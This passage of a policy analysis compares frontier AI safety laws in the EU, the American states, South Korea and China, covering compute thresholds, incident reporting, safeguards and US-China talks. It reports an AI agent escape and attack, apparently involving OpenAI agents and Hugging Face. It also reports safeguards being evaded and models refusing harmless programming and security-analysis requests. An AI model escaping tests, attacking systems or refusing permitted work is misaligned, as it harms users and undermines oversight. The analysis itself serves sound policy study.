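In most of these regimes, the company does the first check, and often the only one. Only China requires approval before a project or public service can begin. The European Commission has the clearest power over a model itself, though according to Lee, South Korea's ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety.

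### What nine Western frameworks share

CSIS compared nine mostly Western frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Only three, the California, New York and Illinois measures, have become binding law. The other six are California's vetoed SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal Anthropic wrote for lawmakers.

All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. All except Anthropic's proposal also call for protection against theft and tampering. Only New York's law and the Seoul commitments have no provisions on whistleblowers.

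The nine frameworks differ much more on which models and harms they cover. SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that operate large computing clusters, while most of the others cover only developers. The American bills all address weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most now include loss of control. The EU's Code also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

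The frameworks also differ on incident reporting. Michigan's bill would let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly sets a 72-hour deadline, although CSIS describes the state's deadline as typically 15 days.

The nine frameworks weren't written independently, so their agreement on the basics is weaker evidence than it looks. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the work on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the report that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few companies commented on nearly all the frameworks. CSIS calls this "coevolution" and describes the shared measures as a minimum that all sides could accept. The shared measures are therefore a good guide to what lawmakers can pass, but not to what would work.

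CSIS didn't include China, whose rules have two features that all nine frameworks lack. A Chinese ethics committee can refuse a project because its social value doesn't justify its risks, whereas the Western frameworks assume the project will go ahead and only cover how to manage its dangers. China's national standard also sets the same numerical pass marks for every company. The nine frameworks leave developers to set their own thresholds, if they require thresholds at all.

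### One company under every law

Suppose an American company with $200 million in yearly revenue trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It keeps the weights private and offers a public chatbot around the world. By the standard estimate, the training compute is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A larger competitor has $700 million in revenue. Its model has one trillion active parameters and learned from 20 trillion tokens:

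6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Regime | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| EU | All systemic-risk duties; maximum fine €15 million | The same duties; maximum fine about €18 million |
| California | Nothing | Safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports |
| New York, from 2027 | Nothing | Much the same as California, plus a statement to the state |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Nothing | Much the same as New York, plus yearly audits from 2028 |
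| South Korea | AI notices and labels; perhaps a local representative | The same, with a representative if it has no Korean office; safety duties if the model meets the other two criteria |
| Japan | Duty to cooperate | Duty to cooperate |
| China | Registration and content tests for the chatbot | Registration and content tests for the chatbot |
| American and British testing | Voluntary | Voluntary |

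In the EU, the smaller company's model is well above the 10²⁵ threshold, so the company has the same obligations as the larger one unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk. Three percent of its revenue is only about €5 million, so its maximum fine would be the higher figure of €15 million, nearly 9% of a year's revenue.

The chatbot brings further duties. Since August, companies have had to tell users when they are dealing with AI, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). They must also add signals that identify AI-generated content, including text, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone supervises both the model and the chatbot because the same company built them. A national authority would usually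 supervise a similar chatbot that a company built on someone else's model.

The smaller company has no duties under the American safety laws because its compute is only 36% of the threshold they set. Even the laws' ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to it, although general consumer law does.

Later training counts towards the American threshold too. At 10 operations per parameter per token, the company could put the model through reinforcement learning on about 16 trillion tokens of practice answers before it crossed the line:

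(10²⁶ − 3.6 × 10²⁵) / (10 × 4 × 10¹¹) = 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

If it crossed the threshold with revenue still at $200 million, it would have only the lighter duties that apply below $500 million. The rule uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company whose revenue grew from $200 million to $700 million in 2027 would not have the heavier duties until 2028.

South Korea's rule on local representatives is harder to apply because sources describe one of its thresholds differently. The International Trade Administration describes it as $6.6 million in revenue from AI services, which the smaller company would easily exceed. KoreaTechDesk, a news site on Korean start-ups, describes it as local AI sales, in which case the company would meet the threshold only if at least about 3.3% of its revenue came from AI sales in South Korea.

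China has no compute or revenue threshold for registration, so it treats the two chatbots the same. Its ethics review would apply to either company only if that company moved its research to mainland China. The US government could invite either company to submit its model for testing if the model did well enough on the NSA's secret test of hacking ability.

The larger company used about 3.3 times as much compute. This difference does not change its duties in Europe or China, but it determines whether three American states regulate its model at all. The American approach makes sense only if compute is a good indicator of how dangerous a model is.

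### Whether compute still tracks danger

Compute is a convenient threshold for regulators, and the most capable models have generally used a lot of it. CSIS traces the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to an executive order President Biden signed in 2023, when reinforcement learning took a much smaller share of training.

The link between compute and ability weakens as developers learn to do more with less compute. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. If a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, an equally capable one would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below the threshold in the American laws but above the EU's. After four years, it would need about 6 × 10²⁴, and the EU's presumption wouldn't apply either. Any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect.

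Training data also affects what a model can do. Moonshot trained one version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with cyberattack material and one without it. The version without it was weaker at hacking, but both presumably used about the same amount of compute, so a compute threshold would not distinguish between them.

California's lawmakers accepted in the law's opening findings, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have had the attorney general propose ways to deal with such companies, though only the legislature could have brought them under the law. The European Commission can already designate a smaller model on its own, which is faster but gives officials more discretion.

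Michigan's bill would instead apply to a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on its models over the previous 12 months. CSIS suspects that the drafters had DeepSeek's cheap but capable R1 in mind. Spending thresholds like these would cover more small models, but computing prices change and outsiders can hardly check a company's internal costs.

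A test of what the model can do would measure danger more directly than compute does, and the American executive order uses one for hacking. But a developer can't know the result before training, and can't easily predict it afterwards if the test is secret. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it because companies seldom publish the figure.

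Even the number of covered models is uncertain. Using Epoch AI's data from May 2026, CSIS counted about 18 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI had estimated 33 by mid-2025. CSIS and Epoch AI presumably required different degrees of certainty before counting a model, but a regulator that relied on either count could easily miss a company.

Training compute can help officials decide which models to examine first, but low compute is a poor reason to exempt a model that has already shown dangerous abilities. The three state laws exempt such a model if its training compute is below 10²⁶ operations.

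### Catastrophic and everyday harm

The American safety laws cover catastrophes but not users' dependence on chatbots. China's ethics committees can consider dependence, but they have no specific instruction to test whether a model can help someone with pathogens. The EU's Code includes both kinds of harm, though it makes assessment compulsory for only four risks.

Having separate rules for the two kinds of harm matters because a safeguard against one can make the other worse. A company might read more of its users' private conversations to catch someone planning an attack, or block medical questions that a nurse needs answered because a poisoner might ask them. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 refused more harmless programming requests, and commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its own systems. An official who deals only with catastrophes has little reason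 to consider these harms, and a privacy regulator may know little about the attack a safeguard is meant to prevent.

The split also creates legal problems for companies. Kyrychenko and colleagues found that a single AI decision can break several laws at once, each with its own penalty. A company could pay several times for one mistake and still get no guidance from any authority on how to balance safety against privacy.

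### How much risk is too much

Suppose the larger company estimates that releasing its model carries a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Neither the EU's Code nor the American state laws give a probability at which the company must stop. The Code tells companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but each company sets its own criteria for accepting the result. The state laws require a published summary of the assessment.

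Lawmakers have some reason not to set a legal limit on the probability of such attacks. Nobody has enough experience of them to distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, so a limit could favour the company with the most optimistic forecast. A limit on test results is easier to check. China has one for harmful answers, but a similar limit for hacking or biology would need a test that officials trusted and could replace as models improved.

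CSIS found that the state bills differ on whether developers must withhold a model that is too dangerous. Without any limit, the decision to release it depends on the company's own tolerance for risk.

### Who has the expertise

Most of the authorities with legal power lack staff who can test a frontier model. California and Illinois direct incident reports to emergency agencies, while New York has given the job to its financial regulator. The EU's AI Office has more relevant staff, but its 38 safety specialists are a small team for the work.

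Funding is part of the problem. New York and Illinois sensibly address it by charging large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so the agencies don't depend entirely on the state budget. Hiring is harder because, as Asia Society points out, small teams inside the leading companies have the deepest knowledge of how to build and test these models.

China has a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a chatbot off the market, but Asia Society found no Chinese agency with both the skill to evaluate frontier risks and the authority to act on them. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese experts abroad, is a network of institutions and doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. South Korea's AI law does provide for a national safety research institute, according to CSET.

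Officials without specialist staff can check whether a document arrived on time but will struggle to tell whether its conclusions are right, so enforcement is likely to concentrate on paperwork.

### Whether safeguards work

Most of the laws assume that companies can reduce the risks they find, but there is little evidence for this. According to CSIS, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that sophisticated attackers can often get around current safeguards and that nobody knows how well many of them work in real use. CSIS concludes that legal mandates alone can't guarantee protection.

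A high success rate in testing can also mislead. Imagine a filter that blocks 99% of attempts to obtain dangerous help. If each attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent. A company might suspend the account after the first few, or the attacker might learn from each failure and do better. Regulators would need to know how long a determined person took to get through and whether the company noticed, and they can't learn either from a published pass rate.

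Companies could produce better evidence by letting outsiders attack their safeguards repeatedly and publishing how many hours each successful attack took. Government testers already do some of this work. None of the laws compared here requires a developer to show that a safeguard has prevented harm after release. That would be hard to prove, because an attack that never happens leaves no record.

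### Results that stop at the border

The larger company may have to report one serious incident to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, under different deadlines and definitions. Meeting one authority's requirements seldom meets another's. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, and Illinois has a similar provision. None of the three states accepts compliance with the EU's Code or a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in the same way.

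The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have come closer to recognising foreign rules. The bill, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms that it hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements. The bill isn't known to have passed. Its recognition clause was useful, and lawmakers could adopt it without the bill's generous protection from lawsuits.

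Even within the United States, lawyers disagree about how much the differences matter. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all of them. Levi and colleagues instead describe an emerging patchwork. Each view is partly right, because a developer can probably use one safety framework in all three states, but deadlines, penalties and audit requirements vary among them.

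Authorities have good reason to be cautious about foreign test results. A hospital in Japan would learn little about a chatbot's medical accuracy from its registration in China. Even a hacking test may cover a different version of the model, with different safeguards. Accepting each other's results would be easier if authorities agreed on how to record the model version, the tools it had and the test conditions. Britain and the United States have already run joint tests, so their results would be a natural place to start.

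### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, are far from mutual recognition, but they have held talks. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society says the Geneva channel did not continue after the American government changed, mainly because diplomats and security officials had run it without the agencies that understood the models.

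China announced a new dialogue after the leaders' summit in Beijing in May 2026. The United States announced one after another summit in September, along with a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could matter if an agent escaped from a test in one country and attacked a company in the other, because the victim's government might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

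The channel would help only if someone at each end could quickly find out what had happened. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, so a call on the first day would have produced no answer. Asia Society warns that leaders' support without capable agencies behind it produces "a channel, not a process". CAISI, a government agency, also has no obvious Chinese counterpart, because China's nearest equivalent is a network.

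Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account called for AI to remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

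Asia Society thinks biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest subject for technical work, because neither government wants other countries or groups to gain weapons knowledge. Cyberattacks are more urgent after July but also more sensitive, since each side suspects the other of hacking it. Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess it properly, and officials in Washington may see that as an attempt to obtain American technology. The talks could still produce a shared format for incident reports, which wouldn't require either side to hand over a model.

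### The case for overlapping rules

Some of this untidiness may be useful, because nobody knows which design works best and a single system could apply the wrong threshold or test everywhere at once. ITIF makes a related criticism of South Korea's single law for industrial strategy, research and regulation, in which one badly designed part can weaken the rest. With several regimes, a mistake in one may be harmless because another covers the same danger. The EU used an older law against Grok when the AI Act wasn't ready, and California has done much the same with OpenAI.

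The argument depends on the regimes failing in different ways. If three laws each had a 50% chance of missing a danger and failed independently, the chance that all three missed it would be 12.5%. If they shared a flaw, that chance would stay at 50%.

The American state laws are closer to the second case. California's reporting rule exempts certain tests, and this exemption may have helped keep the July attack outside the rule. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois Act contain the same exemption, so a developer that used it to avoid reporting an escape in California could probably do the same in New York and Illinois.

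Overlap also uses up scarce expertise. If four authorities each hire two specialists to read the same report, none may have enough people to test the model, and each may assume that another has tested it.

Variety among frameworks is most useful where people disagree about what works, such as whether to rely on auditors, government testers or ethics committees, but much less useful when four authorities want the same facts about one incident in four formats. A common incident report would leave governments almost as free to experiment and would let them compare which problems each approach had missed.
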